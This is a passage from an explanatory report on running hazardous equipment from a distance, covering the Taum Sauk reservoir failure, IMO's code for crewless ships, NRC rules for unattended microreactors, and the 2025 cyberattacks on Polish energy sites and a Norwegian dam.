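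The management explanation fits the events of that autumn best. Different people at AmerenUE knew that the sensors were reading low, that a probe had failed to respond to high water, and how low the wall's lowest point was. Together, these facts meant that the reservoir had no reliable automatic shutoff. The company could have kept the water several metres lower until the diver came, though it would have generated less electricity.

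AmerenUE paid $40 million for the clean-up and created a dam safety programme. The state commission recommended that one official oversee safety at all of AmerenUE's power plants, the Southeast Missourian reported. In August 2007 FERC authorised the company to rebuild the upper reservoir, subject to conditions. FERC had already asked its independent engineers to help review the new design, and intended to apply their conclusions to other pumped-storage reservoirs without spillways.

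AmerenUE's emergency plan listed first-hand observation by plant and security staff as a way to detect trouble. But those staff went home at 6.30 pm, and the pumps ran at night. In September the plan worked because the waves came over in mid-morning, when someone happened to be at the reservoir. People who work beside a machine often notice faults that no procedure tells them to look for, so a company that moves its operators elsewhere may lose these checks without realising it. Before the move, the company should find out what the on-site staff look at, and arrange for a person or a device to keep checking it whenever the machine is running.

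## Crewless ships commanded from shore

A cargo ship without a crew has nobody on board to notice a smell of burning or make repairs, and it may be days from the nearest technician. Its operator also has to decide who is in command. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted a safety code that allows the master, the person in command of a ship, to work in an office on land.

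The code covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, and the remote operations centres that run them. It can apply to a ship because of a single function, such as navigation, even if a crew on board does everything else. Its full text is in an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026).

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. Its provisions use the word "should", and they apply to a ship only if its flag state, the country where it is registered, decides to use them. The treaties on ship safety and collisions still apply, and an autonomous ship has no privileges over other ships.

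### The master's means of intervention

Under the code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for it at all times, even when software is steering. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. A centre in Norway could therefore hand a ship over to one in Singapore. The new master must have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. This is sensible, given that the pipeline controllers at Marshall changed shifts without passing on a leak alarm.

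The master must also "have the means to intervene when necessary". Under other provisions, the master receives the ship's alerts, and can take control in an emergency and keep it until the emergency is over. People must be able to override the automatic navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of that system.

If the master is ashore, all of these powers depend on the communications link. Even an override that is independent of the navigation software may need a satellite to reach the ship.

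The navigation system needs the master's approval before it uses or changes a voyage plan, so the master is in the loop for those decisions. But the system may be allowed to turn away from a fishing boat without approval, in which case the master only supervises. If the link to shore fails, the ship can still avoid the fishing boat, but it can't adopt a new route around a storm unless the master or the ship's approved procedures provided for one in advance.

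### Why the master must sail with the crew

IMO says the master should be on board if there are "crew or persons on board", to ensure the safety of people and operations. It doesn't explain further, but there are good reasons for the rule. In a fire, a master ashore would have to decide from cameras and sensor readings whether people should abandon ship. If the link then failed, the people on board would have nobody in command.

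The rule also prevents a company from saving money by moving the master ashore, where one person could perhaps command several ships, while keeping two engineers on board for repairs. Under the code, the company would have to provide a master on board as well or remove the engineers.

A crewless ship must have a plan for helping people in distress, including somewhere safe for them to stay and a way for them to talk to the remote operations centre. Once it picks up survivors, it has persons on board but no master. The rescue provisions seem to be written for a master who stays ashore and talks to the survivors, but the code contains no explicit exception to the rule that the master should be on board.

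### How a remote operations centre gets approval

A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, issued by that ship's flag state or an organisation acting for it. A centre that runs ships registered in three countries therefore needs approval from all three.

The company first describes what the ship will do, where it will sail, and which tasks people and software will perform. It then assesses the risks and submits a preliminary design for approval. Testing, final approval, and operation follow. The company may use simulations in addition to full-scale tests, but not instead of them. Its test plan must cover how the equipment responds to faults and unexpected inputs, and whether the responses to a lost link work. During testing, the flag state can issue a provisional certificate that limits the ship to a particular area and period.

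The centre's approval also covers the link. Its certificate comes with a record of the communications equipment and the performance the flag state has accepted. IEC 61508 similarly treats a link as part of any safety function that relies on it.

Remote operators need at least the qualifications that international rules require of seafarers, plus training in remote operation. Each ship has its own document setting out the staff it needs. If a centre runs several ships, the flag states must also approve a plan for sharing watches and other tasks among its staff.

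The code does not set a maximum number of ships per operator or expressly limit a master to one ship. But under the code, adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require the flag state to review its assumptions. One person might manage four ships easily on a calm day, but a storm or satellite failure could affect all four at once.

### Why stopping may not make a ship safe

A crewless ship that loses its link to shore and stops its engines keeps moving with the wind and current, whereas a driverless truck can usually brake and wait. Drifting at 2 knots, the ship would reach rocks 6 nautical miles away in three hours. It may have less time in a shipping lane, where another ship approaching at 15 knots from 5 nautical miles away would reach it in 20 minutes unless that ship's crew noticed it and changed course.

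In a storm, a ship without engine power may turn side-on to the waves and roll dangerously, so it may need to keep its engines running to point in a safe direction. Some chemical processes similarly need active cooling after a shutdown, but a ship also has to respond to other traffic.

The code therefore requires a fallback state, a predefined condition that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its approved operating limits. IMO leaves the choice of fallback to the company and the flag state. The table lists some possibilities.

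| Possible fallback | Where it might work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop anchor | Shallow water away from traffic | The anchor drags |
| Hold position with the engines | Open water in moderate weather | The engines fail or the fuel runs out |
| Head slowly into the waves | A storm with plenty of open sea around | The ship reaches a coast or a traffic lane |
| Continue slowly to a waiting area | A busy strait or narrow channel | The sensors miss another vessel |

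None of these fallback states suits a whole voyage. Anchoring is useless in mid-ocean, and a ship holding position in a narrow channel could block it. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

Fallback states also have to work in conditions too severe for normal operation. If a ship's limits allow waves of up to 4 metres and a storm brings 6-metre waves, the ship has to enter its fallback state in those waves. The same storm may have cut its link to shore. Under the code, companies should consider events that could affect several systems at once, but the flag state has to judge whether they have done so well.

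### What must happen when the link fails

Suppose a remote operator is steering a crewless ship across a busy strait at night when the ship's main satellite link fails. The code's requirements would apply roughly in this order.

1. A second channel takes over. The connection must keep its full capacity after any single failure.
2. If heavy rain weakens the second channel, the ship and the centre send the most important data first, following an agreed order. Position and alarms might come before video, for example.
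3. If the ship can still operate within its overall limits, it is in a degraded state and may continue. These limits are its operational envelope, which includes weather, traffic, area and link coverage.
4. If the second channel also fails and the ship can't stay within its envelope, it enters a fallback state. It might continue to a waiting area, using its own sensors to avoid traffic.
5. If it can't remain in the fallback state, perhaps because the engine has stopped too, a contingency plan begins. This might mean dropping anchor and sending a tug.

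The equipment on board must support the fourth step. Engines and electrical systems must tolerate a lost link and support the fallback states. The ship must be able to drop anchor automatically or on a remote command, though only the automatic option works while a link is down. It must also be able to alert its remote operators that it has entered a fallback state, though the message may not reach them until a link returns.

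A ship that loses its link to shore does not always have to enter a fallback state. Companies set connection requirements separately for each part of a voyage, so a ship that navigates itself might be allowed to continue alone across an empty ocean but not through a strait. The code does not limit how long the connection can be lost. A ten-second gap in a harbour could matter more than a ten-minute gap in mid-ocean.

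Some of the ship's protective systems could be less useful when the link to shore is down. For example, the code calls for a system that monitors stability and can suggest a change of speed or course in rough seas. If nobody is on board, no one can act on the suggestion, so the company must decide before the voyage which of these changes the ship may make by itself.

Even when the link is working, intruders may take over the remote operations centre. A separate mechanism must then isolate the centre and cut off its control of the ship. The ship then enters a fallback state, or control passes to another location, possibly the ship itself. The original centre may reconnect only after checks show that it is secure.

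Companies must also define and test how a ship leaves a fallback state. The code does not specify whether a person has to approve this, so a ship could resume by itself when the link returns, as the truck at Goonyella did. The code gives more protection to people working on machinery. It requires a means of preventing remote or automatic activation during the work, and the machinery must restart safely afterwards. A similar rule for trucks might have prevented the near miss during boarding in Western Australia.

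### Legal command ashore and ability on board

With the master ashore and nobody on board, the code divides the five powers roughly as follows.

| Power | Who or what holds it | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The master, who approves the voyage plan | Nobody can approve a new voyage |
| Direct | Remote operators or the ship's navigation system | Only the navigation system can act |
| Change limits | The company, with the flag state's approval | The existing limits remain |
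| Stop or enter a fallback state | The master, remote operators or the ship | The ship can still act |
| Resume | Depends on the ship's approved procedure | Depends on the same procedure |

Authority over a ship that meets these requirements is partly local, because equipment on board can put the ship into a fallback state without the centre. The master has legal command from shore, but the ship must be able to protect itself and others. Flag states may waive some of the code's technical chapters for a particular ship, but the fallback requirement is one of the principles that apply in every case.

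A fallback state must avoid harm and must not create an intolerable risk, but unlike a closed valve, it may be safe only for a limited time, as with BHP's stopped ore train. A ship holding position uses fuel and remains exposed to the weather, so its operators need to know how long each fallback state can last and how soon a tug could arrive.

If the fallback fails while the link is down, neither the master nor the ship's own systems can make the ship safe. Nobody then has effective authority over it, although the master is still legally responsible. Tests reduce this risk only if they resemble the emergency, and the tests of the backup probes at Taum Sauk did not. A ship that holds position well in calm weather may not do so in a gale with one engine out.

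### Responsibility for a ship out of reach

Supporters of the code see the named master as one of its main strengths. Morgan (2026) argues in *IMO Adopts MASS Code* that naming a master establishes who is responsible for a collision when no officer is on the bridge. Morgan calls the master's ability to intervene "a hard condition", but the code is voluntary and uses "should" for this provision. The master also cannot intervene if the link fails.

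A named master can do the most good before the ship leaves port, by refusing to approve the voyage plan if the second link is faulty or the forecast is bad. The code preserves the master's "overriding authority", a long-standing principle that lets a ship's master put safety before the company's instructions. But a master who works ashore may sit close to managers who want the ship to leave on time, so this independence could be harder to maintain than at sea.

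A shipmaster could fairly object to being responsible "at all times" for a ship that nobody ashore can reach. If the ship hits something during an outage, the cause may be a software fault or a poor fallback design that the master did not choose. *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026), from the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA), repeats IMO's announcement without adding a view of its own.

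The code partly addresses this objection. It requires companies that develop or operate the software to be accountable for it, and the ship to keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its automated decisions. Those records could help an investigator distinguish a master's bad decision from a designer's, but the code does not specify how a court should divide the blame.

Seafarers can also point to the manual work a crew does, such as freeing a jammed valve or putting out a small fire. The code calls for sensors to detect and locate fires, a separate means of confirming them, and remotely controlled firefighting equipment, but this equipment can't replace a mechanic. Supporters can reply that a crewless ship has no engineers who could die in an engine-room fire, and that a remote operator could release extinguishing gas without waiting for a crew to get out.

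Morgan also argues that the code gives investors some certainty, since a ship ordered in 2026 may still be in service in the 2050s. In Kei (2026), *MASS Momentum*, an executive at ABS, a classification society that sets and checks technical standards for ships, describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported operation. That description fits the code better than the idea of ships sailing without human involvement.

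### Trials and the binding code

Crewless and remotely operated ships are still rare, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), though a growing number have completed successful trials. Ocean Infinity's shore-run survey vessels show that companies can do useful work this way.

The *Mayflower Autonomous Ship*, a crewless 15-metre research vessel, turned back from its first attempt to cross the Atlantic in 2021 because of a mechanical fault. In 2022 it reached Halifax, Canada, after stopping in the Azores for repairs and later developing another fault. An engineer on board might have fixed some of these problems at sea. The *Yara Birkeland*, a battery-powered container ship designed to sail without a crew, began commercial service in Norway in 2022 with one on board. This let its owner gain experience while people could still take over, but crewed voyages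 are weak evidence of how the ship would cope alone.

IMO plans to gather more evidence during an experience-building phase. Its Maritime Safety Committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), and is due to re-establish a working group there to develop a framework for the phase. IMO expects to adopt a binding code by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

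DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by another classification society, describes 2032 as the earliest date and notes that the committee may need to revisit it. IMO can also adopt the binding code before the experience-building phase is complete. That could be a problem, because serious accidents are rare and a few years of trials may reveal little about them. Suppose 50 ships sail for three years, or 150 ship-years in total, without a serious accident. Dividing three by 150, a common statistical rule, gives 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below one in 50 ship-years. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 ship-years without a serious accident.

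Link failures should be much more common than serious accidents, so IMO could learn more from them by 2030. Flag states could record how often ships enter a fallback state, how long they stay in it, and whether they recover without a tug. Before IMO makes the code binding, those records would show whether ships can cope with a lost link on their own.

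## Microreactors designed to need no operator action

A crewless ship's fallback state depends on engines, sensors and software, any of which may fail while the ship is out of reach. Some designers of small nuclear reactors want to rely on physics instead. If a reactor can shut itself down and stay cool without power, a signal or a person, its operator could work in another city, and a lost link would not endanger its neighbours. This is perhaps the strongest argument for running dangerous equipment from a distance.

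A microreactor generates 20 megawatts of electricity or less, while a large Westinghouse AP1000 generates about 60 times as much, according to Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era*. Possible users include remote communities, military bases and industrial sites with a poor grid connection. Staff could be a large part of the cost, because keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least five employees working 40 hours a week, whether the plant produces 1 megawatt or 1,000.

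### How heat can slow the reaction

In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and two or three more neutrons. If an average of one of these splits another nucleus, the power stays constant. Operators usually raise or lower the power by moving rods that absorb neutrons.

Heat can also lower a reactor's power, because hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, and more neutrons escape as the fuel and other parts of the core expand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a proposed set of US rules, describes this as a natural "braking" effect and would require every reactor it covers to have one.

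Suppose a fault increases the number of neutrons that continue the reaction by 0.2%, and each degree of warming reduces it by 0.004%. The two effects cancel once the reactor has warmed by 50°C, and the power stops rising. If the cooling pumps fail, the reactor gets hotter still and the chain reaction dies away.

The braking effect can also reverse as the reactor cools, and the chain reaction may start again. To stay shut down, a reactor normally needs something that keeps absorbing neutrons, such as rods that drop into the core when the magnets holding them lose power. Designers must also limit how suddenly a fault can increase the reaction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that poor control can raise temperature and pressure very rapidly.

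### Cooling without pumps

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive. The table gives approximate figures for this decay heat after a long period at full power.

| Time after shutdown | Reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat | Reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | 600 kilowatts | 180 megawatts |
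| One hour | 100 kilowatts | 30 megawatts |
| One day | 50 kilowatts | 15 megawatts |

Large reactors usually need pumps to remove this much heat. A small one can lose it through the wall of its vessel to the surrounding air, which warms, rises and draws in cooler air from below. Being small helps because fuel produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. Halving every dimension of a core leaves an eighth of the volume and a quarter of the surface, so each litre of fuel has twice as much surface to cool through.

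A heavy core also warms slowly. If the small reactor in the table contains 50 tonnes of hot graphite, 100 kilowatts of decay heat would warm it by about 4°C an hour even if no heat escaped. At that rate, warming it by 200°C would take two days, and in practice it would take longer because decay heat falls over time. By comparison, the pressure vessel on the oil platform had a process safety time of 30 seconds.

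Many designs also use TRISO fuel, in which layers of carbon and silicon carbide surround each tiny uranium kernel. These layers hold in radioactive material as long as the fuel stays within its temperature limits.

This passive cooling still depends on the condition of the plant. Snow, floodwater or debris could block the air passages, and parts may corrode or crack. Someone has to inspect the passages and parts, since normal temperature readings during ordinary operation may not reveal a blockage in a passage needed only in an emergency.

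### What people still have to do

People load and replace fuel, maintain equipment, guard the site and deal with local emergency services. They also decide when to start the reactor and how much power it should produce. The NRC proposal allows for plants with no personnel on site, but those using more highly enriched uranium would need a physical inventory of their nuclear material at least every six months instead of every twelve, for extra assurance that none was missing.

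A shutdown that prevents a radiation accident can cause other harm. If a village depends on its reactor for heat, an unwanted shutdown in winter could be dangerous, especially if the only person allowed to restart the reactor is hundreds of kilometres away and a storm has cut the communications link. The village would need another source of heat, or someone on site who could restart the reactor safely.

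### The self-reliance test in Part 53

US rules already define a type of plant that doesn't depend on human action in an accident. The NRC's Part 53, in force since 29 April 2026, covers reactors of any size and technology. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, it gives companies flexibility in design and operation based on risk analysis. A plant qualifies as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" if the NRC finds, when it approves the operating licence, that the design meets five conditions. In plainer words than those of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, they are:

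1. The plant meets its safety criteria without counting on anyone to act during an accident.
2. A systematic risk assessment shows that the plant stays within its limits in the events analysed, again without human action.
3. When designers assign each safety function to equipment or people, no function depends on a person.
4. The plant responds using only features that credible human mistakes can't disable, and that won't need someone to operate them by hand if equipment fails.
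5. The analysis finds no important human action that the plant needs as an additional layer of protection.

The fourth condition is especially demanding because it covers harmful actions as well as failures to act. Taum Sauk's backup probes could stop the pumps without an operator, but AmerenUE's staff and contractor had made them ineffective months earlier. A reactor would fail the condition if someone could accidentally disable its protection in the same way. Designers can meet it with physical properties that nobody can switch off, or with equipment that blocks dangerous actions.

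None of the five conditions concerns where the operator works. A company can't meet them by adding a second satellite link or a better control room, because the plant must be safe without any outside command. The rules can require less of operators because designers have built the safety functions into the plant. This supports giving off-site operators authority to start a reactor and direct its output, but not sole authority, because the plant can stop and cool itself.

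### Remote operation in the proposed Part 57

The NRC published its microreactor proposal, Part 57, on 1 May 2026 and took comments until 15 June. The presidential order behind it set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final version, which could differ from the proposal.

To use Part 57, a company would have to show that an accident would expose nobody outside the site to more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan, even if people nearby took no protective action. The reactor could contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium combined. The NRC calculated that large existing reactors contain about 70 to 150 tonnes. Some companies asked the NRC to drop the limit, but the agency proposed to keep it as further protection against very unlikely accidents.

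To calculate the dose, companies could assume a "maximum hypothetical accident", a severe release of radioactive material, however unlikely. They could instead use a "maximum credible accident", which leaves out events they can show are unrealistic. This takes more analysis but may justify a smaller site. For an unattended reactor, the first method is more convincing because it depends less on whether the designers foresaw every sequence of faults.

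The proposal distinguishes between three ways of running a reactor without an operator beside it:

- Remote monitoring means reading plant data from outside the site, without taking any action needed to control the reactor for public safety.
- Remote operation means commanding the reactor from outside the site.
- Autonomous operation means that the plant performs its functions without human intervention, outside commands or active input from a control system.

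A company would have to describe the design features that support whichever of these it planned to use. The control room could be off site, as long as people there could operate the reactor safely and keep it safe in an accident.

The requirements for operators would depend mainly on whether the plant needs them to keep the accident dose below the limit.

| | Operator-dependent plant | Operator-independent plant |
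|---|---|---|
| Operator action needed to stay below the dose limit | Yes | No |
| Type of licence | The NRC licenses each operator | One general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions |
| Examination | The NRC decides who gets a licence, using approved examinations | The company examines its staff under a programme the NRC approves |
| Medical fitness | A physician must examine each operator | No equivalent requirement |

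Part 53 also has general licences. Under Part 57, licence holders would not apply to the NRC individually, but their company would have to train them and report their names every year.

The definition of an operator-independent plant appears less strict than Part 53's test. As the NRC explains it, the definition requires that the plant need no operator action, but not that it withstand credible mistakes. The NRC addresses mistakes elsewhere. For example, it would apply human factors requirements to a control location where an operator or maintenance error could push the dose above the limit. For a plant run from off site, putting both requirements in the definition would be simpler.

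### Shutdown commands and lost links

Under Part 57, every licensed operator would need controls that allow an immediate manual shutdown. If the control room is off site, the shutdown command has to travel over a communications link. At an operator-independent plant, the command would be an additional way to stop the reactor. If the link failed, the operator could not send the command, but the plant should still keep the radiation dose below the limit.

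A plant that needed operator action to stay safe would be much harder to run remotely. If someone had to open a cooling valve within an hour, safety would depend on both that person and the link, as with the remotely operated pressure trip. The person would be more likely to succeed with an hour than with a few seconds, but the company would still need a way to open the valve during an outage.

Even a reactor that needs no operator action might need the link for emergency response. The NRC says staff could use remote monitoring data for emergency preparedness or security, and that protecting the public would then depend on accurate and timely data. If a fire started while the link was down, the reactor might shut down and cool as designed, but nobody would know that the site needed firefighters. An alarm at the monitoring centre that sounds when data stops arriving would help, provided someone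 could reach the site.

The NRC would also let an outside party direct part of the plant's operation through "load following", in which a reactor automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, such as a request for more electricity. The plant would need automatic controls, automatic protection, or a licensed person watching who could intervene immediately. Automatic controls or protection could let a grid company request more power while equipment at the reactor blocked any request that exceeded safe limits.

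Operators would also have the authority to depart from licence conditions in an emergency if public safety required it. The NRC doesn't expect the staff of an operator-independent plant to influence a radiation accident much, but it wants someone to have this authority because nobody can predict every emergency. These operators may go very long periods without controlling the reactor by hand, so their skills could fade, as Bainbridge warned. The NRC would require programmes to maintain those skills, but the company could train its operators without a full simulator.

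The NRC proposes to extend its fatigue-related limits on working hours to people who operate or direct safety-significant equipment from a remote facility. However, companies could write their own fitness-for-duty programmes for plants that need no operator action to stay below the dose limit.

### One operator for several reactors

Part 57 could allow a single licensed operator to oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine. The company would have to support its staffing plan with an analysis of the work, and the NRC would have to approve the plan and any later change to it.

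One operator may be enough if the reactors need attention at different times. If one person oversees 20 reactors and each independently needs attention 1% of the time, two or more will need it at once only about 1.7% of the time. But if a regional power cut shut down all 20, and the operator took 30 minutes to check each one before restarting it, working through them one at a time would take ten hours. This delay would prolong the loss of power or heat, but it would not create a radiation danger if the reactors stay safe without an operator. If they depend on the operator for safety, that person might have to choose which reactor to make safe first.

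A design that needs no operator action is a much better basis for shared supervision than a low average workload. A staffing analysis should also test what happens when all the reactors need attention at once.

### Security, fire and distance

Passive cooling does not prevent theft or sabotage. The NRC already requires security measures for more than 1 kilogram of uranium-235 in enriched uranium, and every reactor under Part 57 would need more than that to run. If intruders could break into a building in one hour and police took three hours to arrive, an off-site guard could only watch. The building would have to delay intruders until police arrived, or the company would need guards nearby.

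The NRC favours building security into the design where possible, using physical barriers instead of relying only on procedures. This could protect a sealed underground reactor quite well. A saboteur could still damage several safety features at once, whereas designers often analyse one equipment failure at a time. The maximum hypothetical accident may cover some of this danger, because it assumes a severe release whatever the cause. An intruder could also try to misuse the remote link, so the NRC would require a cybersecurity programme scaled to the harm an attack could cause.

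Fire is a particular concern at unattended sites. Liquid sodium, one possible coolant, can burn in air. Designers can enclose it and install automatic fire suppression, but a distant operator can't check for a small leak in person or put out a fire that the equipment fails to stop. The company would need an emergency plan and agreements with local responders, but the NRC would not require an emergency planning zone, an area around the plant with protective measures prepared in advance. The NRC reasons that accidents at these reactors would not call for such precautions, a conclusion that depends heavily on the dose calculation being right.

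The NRC warns that small, isolated crews on site can become reluctant to challenge unsafe practices, and suggests that outsiders could observe them by video. This is a good argument for off-site supervision even where a local crew remains, because someone outside the group may be more willing to object.

### Whether regulators can check unproven designs

A company's claim that its reactor needs no operator deserves careful checking, because there may be nobody on site who can correct an error. The NRC expects to issue a Part 57 operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application, if the application is complete and construction and any hearings go smoothly. Power Magazine attributes the faster review to simpler designs, many of which need little or no operator action when something goes wrong.

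The NRC may have fewer experienced people to do this work. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost very senior staff and would replace them with interns and fellows, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs.

Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, have raised a related objection to a separate NRC rule, completed in October 2026, that lets companies reuse data from reactors demonstrated by the Departments of Energy and Defense. Some commenters feared that the rule would weaken independent civilian oversight, and others pointed to differences in acceptable risk and containment. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently, and it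 added text saying that applicants must meet the same safety standards. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must also identify differences between the demonstration and commercial reactors that could affect safety, including differences in site and hazards.

The reply is reasonable for data on fuel or cooling, but a demonstration with engineers beside the reactor provides much less evidence about running it from another city. The NRC describes remote and autonomous operation as a "paradigm shift", and asked the public whether to allow it and what further requirements it would need.

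Under Part 57, a company could ask the NRC to treat questions settled for one reactor as settled for later ones of the same design. This would save repeated work, but an error in the first review could then affect a whole fleet. But if a fault were discovered at one reactor, the operators of all the others would know to look for it.

### Experience so far

No commercial microreactor was operating when Canary Media reported on the proposal in 2026. The closest operating experience comes from research and test reactors, which have run for decades at power levels from a few watts to tens of megawatts, some of them in densely populated areas. They provide good evidence that small reactors can be safe, but they normally run with operators present.

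Engineers have also tested passive safety directly. In April 1986, engineers in Idaho switched off the main cooling pumps of Experimental Breeder Reactor-II at full power, after disabling the automatic shutdown that would normally have followed. The reactor's power fell by itself, and the fuel was not damaged. In 2023, tests at China's HTR-PM, a larger gas-cooled plant, showed that its reactors could lose their decay heat without powered cooling.

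These tests support the physics, but only for those designs and under planned conditions. They don't show whether air passages stay clear during ten years at an unattended site, whether a remote operator would notice a slow leak, or how well one person can oversee a fleet of reactors. For a new microreactor, the claim that it is safe without operators still rests largely on analysis and on tests of individual parts.

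More evidence may come from the US Army's Janus programme, which in August 2026 awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate microreactors at military bases. Three of Radiant's 1-megawatt Kaleidos reactors may go to Fort Benning. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), the NRC had still not licensed Radiant's fuel facility in Tennessee as of 23 November 2026. The licence would let Radiant receive and prepare fuel there, but the company would need separate approval to fuel and test complete reactors at the site.

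The first reactors at military bases could help test remote operation if crews stayed on site during the trials. Engineers could cut the outside link for several days, simulate equipment faults, and record every time someone had to step in. They could also have the off-site staff diagnose each fault from their screens before hearing what the crew had found.

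## Cyberattacks on remotely controlled energy sites in Poland and Norway

On 29 December 2025, attackers cut the communication links between Polish grid companies and at least 30 wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. Eight months earlier, intruders had taken over the remote controls of a small dam in Norway and opened a valve, which stayed open for four hours. Nobody was hurt in either case. A site that runs well without its remote operator may still have no defence against an intruder who sends commands in the operator's place.

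### What the Polish grid companies lost

A wind or solar farm sends its electricity to a substation, which raises the voltage and passes the power to the regional grid. Nobody normally works at these substations. The company that runs the regional grid monitors them and sends them commands through an on-site device called a remote terminal unit. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, found that damage to these units directly caused the loss of communication.

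The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms as intended, according to a US government alert quoted by CyberScoop. If a power line had become overloaded, a company could not have used the usual link to order a farm to reduce its output. The substations typically had a backup link, but it would not help if the unit that receives the commands had stopped working.

The attack came during cold weather and snowstorms, shortly before New Year's Eve. A link's average availability over a year is a poor guide to this kind of failure, because an attacker can choose the worst day and cut many links at once.

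ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) put the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly 5% of the national total. The Polish government gave conflicting accounts of the danger. Notes from Poland (2026) quoted an early official account that the country came "very close to a blackout", but Prime Minister Donald Tusk said a blackout "was never on the table", according to Polskie Radio. The technical evidence supports Tusk. CERT Polska reported that the attack did not affect the national grid's stability, and that losing all 30 farms would not have either.

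### Why the farms kept running

A wind turbine has its own controller, which turns it to face the wind, adjusts the angle of its blades and stops it if the wind is too strong. Solar farms have inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid and disconnect if the voltage or frequency goes out of range. At the substation, protection relays detect electrical faults and open circuit breakers to isolate them. None of this equipment needs a command from the grid company to perform these basic functions.

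At two sites the attackers also disabled protection relays, which was potentially more dangerous than cutting the link. A relay usually opens a breaker by sending it an electric current, so a disabled relay leaves the breaker closed. If a short circuit had occurred at one of these substations, another relay would have had to disconnect it, perhaps after more damage. The pressure trip on the oil platform, by contrast, closes its valve when it loses power.

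The attack could have been much worse if the farms had relied on remote commands for safety. If a turbine had needed one to stop in high winds, a snowstorm could have destroyed it while the link was down. Designers could prevent this by making every farm shut down when it loses its link, but then an attack on communications would also cut the electricity supply. Poland could have managed without these 30 farms. Losing ten times as many could have removed up to 12 gigawatts, compared with the country's record output of 30 gigawatts, set two weeks later, according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026).

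When a wind farm loses its remote link, it is usually better for it to keep running under local control than to stop. If the link stays down, the farm's controller could reduce output to a level agreed in advance, so that the farm doesn't overload the grid while nobody can command it.

In its account of the farms, CERT Polska does not explain how or when the grid companies regained remote control. ThaiCERT described some of the equipment as damaged beyond repair, so technicians probably had to visit many of the sites. Olszewski (2026), a state secretary at Poland's digital ministry, told parliament that two national response teams had handled the incident and that Poland had not asked the EU or NATO for support.

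### Two heat and power plants

The attackers also targeted a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They tried to destroy data on its computers, but the plant's security software blocked the attempt. In July 2026 Britain and the EU announced sanctions over a wider Russian cyber campaign. Euronews' *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign* (2026) quoted a claim that the Polish attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity, but CERT Polska's similar figure refers to heat customers.

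A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, did lose the use of some equipment. At about 7 am on the same day, an intruder stopped the controllers for its steam turbine and water treatment system and locked the staff out of them. The plant could no longer produce heat and electricity together. At about 7.30 am, the operators began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or power, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

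This plant is better evidence for keeping staff on site than the oil platform, where the failure calculations gave little reason to do so. The operators had time to act, working backups and physical access to the controllers. An automatic trip could have stopped the turbine but not rebuilt a controller that an intruder had locked.

### The open valve in Norway

The Norwegian dam holds back Lake Risevatnet in Bremanger, on the west coast. It mainly serves fish farming and isn't part of the power grid. Shepparton News, citing the broadcaster NRK, reported that intruders gained access on 7 April 2025 to a system that remotely controls one of the dam's valves.

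The hackers released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours, according to the authorities' figures in Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025). That is about 7,200 cubic metres, roughly one seven-hundredth of the water that escaped at Taum Sauk. The dam's owner, Breivika Eiendom, noticed the abnormal activity that day and reported it to the authorities three days later, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025).

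Nobody was hurt because the river could easily carry the extra water, with levels well below flood capacity according to Water Power Magazine. Dissent (2025), citing the Norwegian trade outlet Energiteknikk, noted in *Hackers breach Norwegian dam, open valve at full capacity* that even with the valve fully open, the flow was barely above the dam's required minimum. The valve's size, which no remote command could change, therefore limited the harm.

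A video of the dam's control panel, marked with the name of a pro-Russian group, appeared on Telegram. Beate Gangås, head of Norway's police security service, said such attackers don't necessarily want to cause damage but "intend to show what they are capable of", according to Euromaidan Press' *Norway’s domestic intelligence suspects Russian trace in cyber sabotage of dam*. If that was the aim at Bremanger, the mild outcome is weak evidence of what a more hostile intruder could do at a larger dam.

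### Lost and hijacked command channels

The two attacks call for different protection because the grid companies in Poland lost their authority over the farms, while an intruder in Norway gained the owner's authority over the valve.

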